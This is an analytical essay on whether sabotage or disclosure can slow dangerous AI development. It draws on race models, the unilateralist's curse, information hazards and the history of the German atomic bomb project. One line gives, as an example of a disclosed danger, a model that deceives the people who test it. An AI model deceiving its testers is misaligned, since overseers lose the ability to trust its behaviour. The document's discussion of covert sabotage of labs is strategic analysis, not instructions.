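# Sabotage and disclosure as ways to slow dangerous AI development, and how each can backfire

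## What slowing a project means, and what counts as backfiring

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human experts at most mental work. Some researchers think the attempt could end in catastrophe. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider catastrophe, including human extinction, likely on the present course. People who believe this about a particular project sometimes have the means to interfere with it. Suppose an engineer at an AI company concludes that the model her team is training is dangerous. She can quietly damage the work, or she can tell a regulator or a newspaper what she knows. A rival state with an agent in the same building could do either, and it could also launch an air strike.

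Sabotage is deliberate interference that damages or delays a project, usually in secret, whether through computer networks, an insider or physical damage. An overt attack, such as an air strike, is interference by someone who wants to be known or cannot hide. Disclosure makes hidden facts about a project known to a regulator, a rival, the press or the public. Sabotage acts on the project directly, while disclosure slows it only if someone who learns the facts acts on them. Sabotage or disclosure backfires if it was meant to lower risk but raises it instead, not if it merely fails.

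The effect of a disclosure depends on what it reveals. News of a danger ("this model deceives the people who test it") gives regulators, the public and other developers a reason for caution. News of a capability ("this company has a model that does the work of a research team") also shows rivals how far behind they are. Anyone who reads a published method can learn how to do the same. A single leak can easily reveal all three. People will tell an engineer who warns of a danger that she is exaggerating, so she is tempted to prove her point by describing what the model can do, and then to prove that by describing how it works. These details make her more credible, but they also make the leak more useful to imitators.

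Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A leaked method is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, like a weapon blueprint or the genetic sequence of a pathogen. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail. Knowing that a fission bomb is possible may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, so news of a capability can help a rival even if it reveals nothing about the method. A warning that contains only published facts can still create an attention hazard, because someone who wants to do harm has countless avenues to search and the warning points to a good one. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may infer that the idea is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that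 became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### What delay is supposed to buy

The case for slowing AI rests mostly on what people could do with the extra time. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that even a couple of years could be worth a huge effort, because safety research and policy work would continue. Relations between states also change, so an agreement that is out of reach one year may be possible the next. Public opinion can change even faster, as it did in February 2020 when the pandemic was spreading. Grace also thinks restraint is more common than technologists assume. For example, hardly anyone pursues human cloning, though it would presumably be profitable. Another of her examples, a ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, also shows the harm caution can do, since the disease killed 500,000 people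 a year during the ban.

She reports the objection that efforts to slow AI will mostly slow the people who listen, so careless developers will get there first. Other objections are that the delay will be too short to matter, that campaigning for it will make enemies of the AI researchers whose cooperation safety depends on, that advanced AI might reduce other threats to humanity, and that people now alive would lose its benefits if it came late. Barnett and Scher, who want the world to be able to halt frontier development, acknowledge that a halt would be difficult and would delay AI's benefits. They also think the necessary research could take decades. If they are right, a delay of a few months is worth little unless it leads to a longer one.

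Some people argue that faster progress is safer. In their view, steady progress leaves fewer sudden jumps for one party to exploit, and safety research may work best on systems close to the dangerous ones, which would be a reason to save any slowing for the end. Grace says these arguments could go either way and that she knows of no decisive analysis. The timing argument seems especially problematic for a saboteur, who may be able to use her access only once.

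Grace answers the arms-race objection with a small game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Building is then always the better choice. This changes if any building brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten units. Building alone is now worth −1 on average, against 0 if both refrain. If the other player builds, building is worth −6 and refraining −10. Each player does best to copy the other, so the choice depends on what each believes the other is doing, and a disclosure can change that belief.

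The result depends on numbers that Grace admits she made up. With her payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other player does if the chance of doom is below 45%, and it is never the better choice above 90%. The median machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%, which would leave both players racing. If extinction is much worse than a loss of ten units, as it surely is, the 45% threshold drops, so two players who trust each other to refrain have reason to do so at a much lower chance of doom. The 90% threshold stays the same, because once the other player builds, the danger is the same whether or not one joins in. So the game doesn't prove that restraint is rational, least of all against an opponent who is already building. Grace has a more detailed model for that case, in which one side's safety work partly protects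 the other. With some plausible numbers, the best reply to a racing opponent in that model is to go as slowly as possible.

Grace says that talk of slowing AI makes people think of industrial sabotage or terrorism, which puts them off the subject. She lists persuasion, negotiation, public demonstrations of risk, limits on computing power and restraint in publishing as ways to slow AI, but does not list sabotage.

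### Net delay

A setback to one project delays a dangerous capability only until another project reaches it. Suppose the leader needs 12 more months to reach the capability and the second project needs 15. If sabotage sets the leader back six months, to 18, the second project gets there first, in month 15, and the capability arrives three months later than it would have. Those three months are the net delay, which is how much later a dangerous capability first arrives in any project after accounting for rivals and repairs.

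| What happens | Leader (months) | Second project (months) | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 12 | 15 | none |
| Leader loses six months | 18 | 15 | 3 months |
| Leader loses six, then makes up four | 14 | 15 | 2 months |
| Leader loses six, second project speeds up by four | 18 | 11 | −1 month |
| A rule holds both back by six months | 18 | 21 | 6 months |

If the second project continues at the same pace, sabotaging the leading project can delay the danger by no more than the second project's lag. If the second project speeds up, the danger may arrive earlier than it would have without the sabotage. The second project also takes the lead, which is worse if it is the more careless of the two, and a change in the lead can alter how much safety work each side thinks it has time for. A rule that binds every project is not subject to this limit. Sabotage cannot directly produce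 such a rule, but disclosure sometimes can, provided governments or companies respond to it.

How long AI development can be delayed therefore depends on how close the projects are to one another. Epoch AI, which tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

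Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a visual test based on furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. However, the outside services that run open models for private testers may degrade them, which would inflate the difference.

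The leader's nearest rival is usually another closed company, and none of these figures measures the gap between them. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. Epoch AI's table gives them 155.9 and 155.3 points, well within the margin of error. Releases are an imperfect guide to what companies have in-house, but if the two were really that close, setting either back six months would have delayed the frontier very little. The four-month figure is closer to the delay an attacker could hope for by stopping every closed developer at once, and even then only if the open developers did not depend on the closed ones for ideas. Grace quotes a similar guess by Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to start the debate on AI risk: if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would get there perhaps a year later.

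### When anyone can act alone

Suppose the engineer has weighed all this and thinks exposing the project would do good, but her colleagues know what she knows and have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why their silence should worry her. If any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person with the most favourable estimate of the step decides for all of them. The more people there are, the further above the truth the highest estimate tends to be. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The paper's historical example is the *Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it, although the four governments thought to know the mechanism had each decided to keep it secret.

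If each of N people has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that chance is about 41% with five people and about 88% with twenty.

The curse applies to sabotage too, because whoever has the darkest view of the project tends to make the decision. It also applies to the builders, since the most optimistic company can go ahead even if all the others hold back. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives future AI as an example of where the curse applies, because it combines new technology, little regulation and a small chance of enormous harm.

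Real colleagues' errors aren't independent, however, because they read the same internal reports. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) say in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that this calls for a far more complex model, but a rough calculation suggests that shared errors make it less likely that somebody acts. If the five errors coincide completely, the chance falls from 41% to 10%. In an intermediate case, where one false report misleads all five people one time in twenty and they otherwise err independently, just often enough to keep each person's error rate at 10%, somebody acts about 28% of the time.

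Correlated errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make a majority vote less effective as a remedy. If the five actors err independently, a majority approves the harmful act less than 1% of the time. When their errors come from a shared false report, that rises to about 5%, because all five make the same mistake together.

The formula also assumes that nobody considers why the others have held back. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* drops this assumption. The engineer's choice matters only if all her colleagues stay silent, and their silence suggests that they saw something discouraging, so she should sometimes hold back despite a favourable impression. Suppose fifteen people have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and they regard a wrongful act and a wrongful silence as equally bad. In equilibrium, each acts on a favourable impression only about 15% of the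 time. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step drops from about 99% to about 43%. However, when the step would have been good, all fifteen stay silent about 18% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which a person in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. She might talk to the others, or imagine how they would vote. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is an awkward case for the principle, because most of his peers with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. A reasonable reply is that the imagined vote could include outsiders, such as the American public, but that would let a whistleblower choose voters who agree with her.

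Armstrong's more practical answer is that institutions often catch individual errors. A chemist can safely pass a doubtful molecule along, for example, because years of drug trials will test it. A report to a competent regulator has some of that protection, since someone else checks the claim before anyone acts on it. Covert sabotage skips that check, and a saboteur can hardly ask her colleagues beforehand whether they agree.

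### How an act can backfire

A rival may speed up, either because it learned from a leak what is possible or because a setback to the leader gave it a chance to win. The rival may have been accelerating already, so the evidence to look for is a decision it made because of the sabotage or disclosure.

A project that has suffered sabotage or a leak has good reason to tighten its security, disperse its work and tell outsiders less. These changes would reduce observability, meaning how well outsiders can judge what the project is doing and how far it has got. They would hamper inspectors as much as saboteurs.

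Conflict may escalate, especially between states. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where governments hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. The best-known version of this arrangement is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The messenger may also lose credibility. A warning that turns out false or premature gives people a reason to ignore the next one, even if it is right. Bostrom describes a related hazard, in which serious academics avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear for their own reputations. Sabotage could similarly discredit people who took no part in it, if AI researchers came to see everyone who worries about safety as a possible saboteur.

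## How setbacks and information change risk in a race model

Sabotage and disclosure change both when a dangerous AI arrives and how carefully competitors work until then. A net delay of three months may do harm if everybody spends it cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a small model for calculating the effect on how carefully competitors work.

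In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, assigned at random before the race, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team. A winning team with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% risk of causing a disaster.

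A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has high enmity even if it doesn't hate its rival. The model stops at e = 1, so it leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. However, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers actors who think coming second would be infinitely bad.

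The last part of the model is what the teams know when they choose. With no information, a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own, and with public information, every team knows every team's capability.

### What a lead is worth

In a race between two teams under public information, with the leader 0.4 ahead and e = 1, the leader might choose a safety level of 0.7. The follower can then overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of success. Because e = 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so it undercuts, and the leader would have done better to choose a lower safety level. The follower has nothing to gain from undercutting only when the leader comes down to 0.4, because it would have to drop its own safety to zero to win.

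Let d be the lead, e the enmity and s the leader's safety level. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just below s − d and can expect about that much. The follower does better by undercutting when s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is larger than 1. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. The risk of disaster is 1 − d/e, and it falls to zero once the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

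| What happens | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivalry, no interference | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Leader loses 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Follower loses 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Milder rivalry, no interference | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Enmity then doubles | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Enmity doubles and follower loses 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 30% |

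In the second row, sabotaging the most advanced project, the one a worried person would naturally pick, raises the risk because the setback uses up the margin that had let the leader be careful. A larger setback brings the risk below its original 60% only if the leader loses more than 0.8, twice its lead, so that the other team ends up further ahead than the first one was. If the leader loses 0.6, for example, the old follower is ahead by only 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

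Setting the follower back works much better in this model, but a third team can limit the benefit. If another project is 0.5 behind the leader, setting the second team back by 0.3 widens the lead only from 0.4 to 0.5, so the risk falls to 50% instead of 30%.

Leaking a method has the same effect as sabotaging the leader. If the leak raises the follower's capability by 0.3, the lead is again 0.1 and the risk is again 90%.

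An attack on the right target can still backfire if it increases the target's enmity. In the milder rivalry, where the risk is 20%, a loss of 0.3 for the follower would eliminate the risk if nothing else changed. But if the follower discovers who attacked it and its enmity doubles, the risk rises to 30%. The attack backfires if it raises enmity above 0.875. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's, because only the follower is deciding whether to undercut. Angering the leader therefore makes no difference in the two-team case.

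### Knowing the standings

The most surprising result in the paper concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each capability at random, with every value from 0 to some maximum μ equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private | Public |
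|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

The race is always safest when no team knows where it stands. Each team then already has a one in two chance of winning, and cutting safety would make its victory more dangerous while improving its odds only a little.

Private information makes weak teams reckless, because they know they will probably lose unless they take risks. But a reckless team wins only if its rival is also weak, and the chance that both are weak falls quickly as μ grows. Under public information, the leader is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, however capable both are. Close races also become rarer as μ grows, but more slowly, so public information is more dangerous in most of the table. The exception is the fourth row, where enmity and μ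 are both low. With e = 1, μ = 2 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%, which counts against any disclosure that draws new competitors into the race.

These are averages over all possible leads, but a person deciding whether to disclose something may know the actual lead. In the first row, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when they have no information, so the risk is 50%. Publishing the standings raises the risk to 90% if the lead is 0.1 and lowers it to 30% if the lead is 0.7. Disclosure lowers the risk whenever the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

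### When the better team can lose

In this model, the team with the highest score wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with a weighted lottery between two states. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap in scores and on m, the decisiveness of the race. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m goes to infinity, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and its safety level approaches d/e, as in the earlier model.

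In the race model, publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. If states learn they are far apart, they compete less because the one behind sees little hope of catching up. But if they learn they are close, they drop their precautions to get ahead. This second effect is very strong in the earlier model, where the smallest cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. When luck matters, the same cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so two closely matched states have much less reason to make it.

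Luck also adds risk, because the weaker and usually less careful state wins more often. Under public information, the gain in caution outweighs this added risk, and overall risk falls quickly as the race becomes less decisive. Under private information, where each state knows only its own capability, a weak state changes its behaviour more slowly. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities makes disaster less likely in less decisive races. Private information is never safer than complete ignorance.

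The crossing point shouldn't be treated as a threshold for real races, because nobody has measured m for AI and the crossing point changes with the other numbers. At these values, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a perfectly decisive race give almost the same risk for both conditions, about 49.5%, so publicity adds danger only in races that are decisive but still partly depend on luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures and the remaining steps become clear. If so, publishing the standings is safer early in a race than near its end. A disclosure might itself raise decisiveness if it shows that a particular method works and that more effort on it will bring success. They don't model this effect. In their model, decisiveness is fixed and known to both sides, and the budgets and number of competitors are also fixed.

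Their historical examples fit the theory but hardly test it. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The United States saw that it was narrowly behind and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without provoking its rivals to build their own. Each case illustrates one combination of gap and secrecy, but the cases also differed in many other ways.

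An extension of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system is dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. The loser is also likely to be the weaker and more reckless side. Risk rises in all three information conditions, and in a decisive race it can approach its maximum even when enmity is fairly low. This weakens the case for protecting the leader's margin, since a careful winner no longer guarantees a safe outcome.

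### If time makes AI safer

A setback of 0.3 to both teams leaves the lead at 0.4 and the risk at 60%. Delay alone does not reduce risk in the race model, because capabilities are fixed and a team can choose any level of safety immediately. Most people who want to slow AI believe instead that safety research needs time.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a constant rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk grows, or at least doesn't shrink, as the firm gets further above it. In this model, a setback to the leader immediately lowers the danger, until the other firm passes it or the leader recovers. Sabotage therefore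 has the opposite direct effect from the one it has in the older model.

The indirect effect can also be reversed. If racing is only slightly dangerous, the firms race. In a middle range of danger, there are two equilibria (patterns in which neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone). In one, both firms race. In the other, the leader slows to the pace of safety, lets its rival catch up, and both then keep to that pace. Above that range, both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from the middle range, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and racing is worth 0.345 times its initial profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 times that profit if the rival keeps racing after catching up, but by their formulas about 0.370 times if the rival then slows too.

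Now suppose a saboteur sets the follower back by 0.3, so that the gap is 0.4. By the same formulas, slowing down at once is worth only about 0.339 to the leader, even if the rival would reciprocate, because the leader would have to hold back for so long before the two are level. It does better to keep racing, at least for a while. A wider lead, which bought safety in the first model, has removed the leader's reason for restraint. (The units of the two models aren't comparable, so only the direction of the change matters here.)

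*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much an extra month of development reduces the risk of catastrophe. Its model covers the period from the automation of machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule limiting how much computing power they may use for research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. At racing speed, one extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which reduces the risk from 75% to about 73%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are illustrations of a mechanism, not predictions.

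A saboteur may not gain even those two percentage points. Gan assumes that safety research continues while capability research slows, but both run on the same chips, so destroying the chips stops both. Delay can also increase the danger if the risk comes from having a system of a given power in use, rather than from the jump to the next one. Each additional month is then another month of exposure, and safety research has to improve fast enough to make up for it.

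One lab's restraint also achieves much less in this model than a rule for all labs, because its rivals slow down less than it does. A setback forced on one lab is probably limited in a similar way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a related model with a leader and a follower. The follower can cause a catastrophe itself, so stopping the leader leaves that danger unchanged, and the follower's safety knowledge grows at half the leader's rate.

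The importance of enmity holds up better than the importance of the lead. The contest, Gan's term for the pull of a commercial prize that goes mostly to whoever arrives first, explains on average 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and following a common rule. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, rushing would give no lab an advantage, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In the older model, by contrast, two equally capable teams with public information drop all precautions and disaster is certain, because a team can still win by being less careful than its equal. A single leak doesn't have the same effect as every lab publishing, because the rival that benefits from it can keep its own work secret. Gan adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals read them too.

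### Watching each other

Teams in the race model choose once, so they can use information about a rival only to compete with it. When firms can respond to each other over time, they can also use it to reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can therefore race unseen for the whole lag and keep its lead. In a middle range of risk, firms keep going slowly only if the lag is short enough. Revealing progress inside the companies makes the race safer in that range, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest doing this through outside evaluators who work within the companies. A one-off leak is less useful because firms need repeated checks that their rivals are still going slowly.

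Faster news about a rival can sometimes do harm, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm can stop for good, and its rival learns of this after a random delay. When news travels very slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When it travels fast enough, and each firm trusts the other to act rationally, both stop in every equilibrium. But if each has some doubt about whether the other would ever stop, faster news can make things worse at first. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other to go first. Once news travels faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile again.

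### A regulator, and news of danger

The teams in the race model are unregulated. Suppose a regulator forbids any safety level below 0.5 in the earlier case of a bitter rivalry with a lead of 0.4. The follower can then no longer cut safety enough to overtake a leader at 0.9, so the leader can choose that level, and the risk falls from 60% to 10%. If sabotage has cut the lead to 0.1, the rule still lowers the risk from 90% to 40%. A disclosure that leads to such a rule can therefore reduce risk by far more than it adds by changing the teams' relative positions.

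The rule works this well only because labs in the model can get safety whenever they want it. When Gan makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, but doesn't limit their speed, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, far above the 4% he gets by limiting research. He draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, and in his model it doesn't slow the race. Penalties might also help. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster, but any disaster harms only the developer who caused it. Fines and the loss of a licence would bring real companies closer to that position.

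The remaining assumption, that everyone already knows how dangerous a given safety level is, matters most for whistleblowers. It leaves only who is ahead to disclose, but a whistleblower might instead reveal that a system deceives its testers. The model can represent this disclosure as a change in enmity (e), the loss from a rival's victory relative to the loss from a disaster. If the teams come to believe that a disaster would be twice as bad as they had thought, e halves. With a lead of 0.4, a fall in e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* similarly finds that a higher known hazard makes restraint easier and racing harder to sustain.

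A warning can thus lower the risk even if it reveals a close race, provided it frightens the teams enough. With the lead at 0.1, however, e would have to fall to 0.25 to bring the risk down to 60%. The warning also has to frighten the follower, because the leader's safety depends on the follower's willingness to undercut it. An engineer who convinces only her own leading company therefore changes nothing in this model. The company would like to be more careful, but it would risk losing the race unless the follower believed her too.

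## The German atomic bomb project, 1939–1945

Many of the physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb were confident, wrongly, that Germany was ahead of them. Race models leave out this kind of error, because their teams may know who is ahead or know nothing but are never confidently wrong. To stop Germany, the physicists tried secrecy and then a warning to the American president. The Allied governments later added sabotage.

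In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split (a fission) releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which can power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933 and feared what Germany would do with it.

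### Szilárd's attempt at secrecy

Szilárd wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission. When he suggested this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what followed from the participants' letters, cables and recollections. On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that a bomb might be possible, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, about his own uranium work and a refugee colleague who needed help, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable had come after several weeks, the French assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

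The Columbia group had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They were finishing their papers on 15 March when German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought secrecy was wrong, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers back. Szilárd and his friends then won over leading British physicists, a competing laboratory in Washington and Niels Bohr, who had some doubts. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The main thing the plan still lacked was French consent.

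Joliot-Curie refused to join the secrecy pact. He disliked secrecy on principle and thought reactors were a much nearer prospect than bombs. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as he knew, by two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. If others published first, his group might lose the funding it needed for nuclear power research. An American news service had also wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. He was like a player in Grace's game, for whom restraint makes sense only if the other side shows it too. Fermi might have persuaded him by writing to ask for secrecy, but Joliot-Curie learned from Fermi's letter only that he had competition.

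On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that the French results prompted official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

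It is uncertain whether the French paper of 22 April 1939 prompted the German project. Historians usually date Joos's letter to the same day, so he was more likely reacting to the March paper or to talk among colleagues. Harteck said after the war that he had written because research had so little support. Newspapers were also covering the subject. Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline of 30 April about a bit of uranium that could wreck New York. French silence might have delayed the German project by some months, but it could hardly have prevented it, since fission had been discovered in Germany.

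The French work may have mattered more on the Allied side. A participant recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II* that it strongly influenced the French government and then the British, which in turn influenced the American. Thomson later chaired MAUD, the committee of British physicists whose July 1941 report found that a bomb was feasible.

### Graphite and what secrecy achieved

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare, heavier kind of hydrogen. Graphite was far easier to get by the ton. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got 3.0 millibarns, a very low value. (A barn is a unit of the target area a nucleus presents to neutrons, and a larger area makes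 absorption more likely.) Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, sided with Szilárd, and the figure stayed secret.

Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Heidelberg in January 1941, using the purest graphite that German industry produced in quantity. They let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length L, which indicates how far the neutrons get before something absorbs them. The absorption σₐ then follows from

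σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

where N is the number of carbon atoms per unit of volume and σₛ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. A diffusion length of 36 cm gave 9.2 millibarns. Bothe burned some of the graphite, found that the impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7 of this, and attributed the remaining 7.5, give or take 1, to carbon itself. Karl-Heinz Höcker, another member of the German project, had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe advised against graphite, and the Germans came to depend on heavy water, which they could get in quantity only from the Vemork plant in occupied Norway.

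According to the usual story, Bothe blundered and American secrecy kept the Germans from noticing. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), though they agree that Bothe's figure for neutron absorption in carbon was wrong. He took carbon's scattering cross-section, σₛ, to be 4 barns when it is about 4.9, and because he divided by σₛ to calculate absorption, his result was about a fifth too high. Fermi used nearly the same wrong value for σₛ. Bothe also missed the boron in his graphite, which absorbs neutrons very strongly but escapes when graphite burns, so it didn't show up in the ash.

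With both errors corrected, carbon itself is suitable for a reactor, but the German graphite still is not. Park and colleagues find that Bothe's material had a neutron absorption cross section of 7.7 millibarns, including the effect of boron, compared with 4.1 for the graphite made specially for Fermi's first reactor and 5.5 for the worst American sample. A reactor made of German graphite would have been impractically large.

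The difference came mostly from the coke used to make graphite. The Americans found an exceptionally clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and the government gave their order the highest priority in war production. German manufacturers had lost their American imports in January 1940, and the steel industry badly needed the remaining coke. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about it by February 1942, but its reviewers still rejected graphite because they thought it was practically impossible to make it any purer.

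The Germans discovered for themselves that the impurities were part of the problem, which was the most useful thing they could have learned from Fermi's paper, but it changed nothing. If the paper had been published in 1940, they would have known this before committing to heavy water and might have searched harder for clean carbon. Hanle did eventually find a sugar with almost no boron. Keeping the paper secret may therefore have helped, but probably much less than people usually claim. It also hurt an ally, since British researchers hadn't seen Fermi's value either and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

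After the French refusal, fission researchers took another year to adopt fuller secrecy. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but American journals continued to publish. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists described the first step towards making plutonium in the *Physical Review*, without realising its relevance to bombs. The resulting protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to set up a committee that vetted American papers on fission. The government took no part, and the committee relied entirely on editors and authors to cooperate.

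### What the missing papers gave away

Georgii Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had been drafted into the army, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. Bostrom pointed out that secrecy carries this danger, because the effort to hide an idea shows others that it is worth having.

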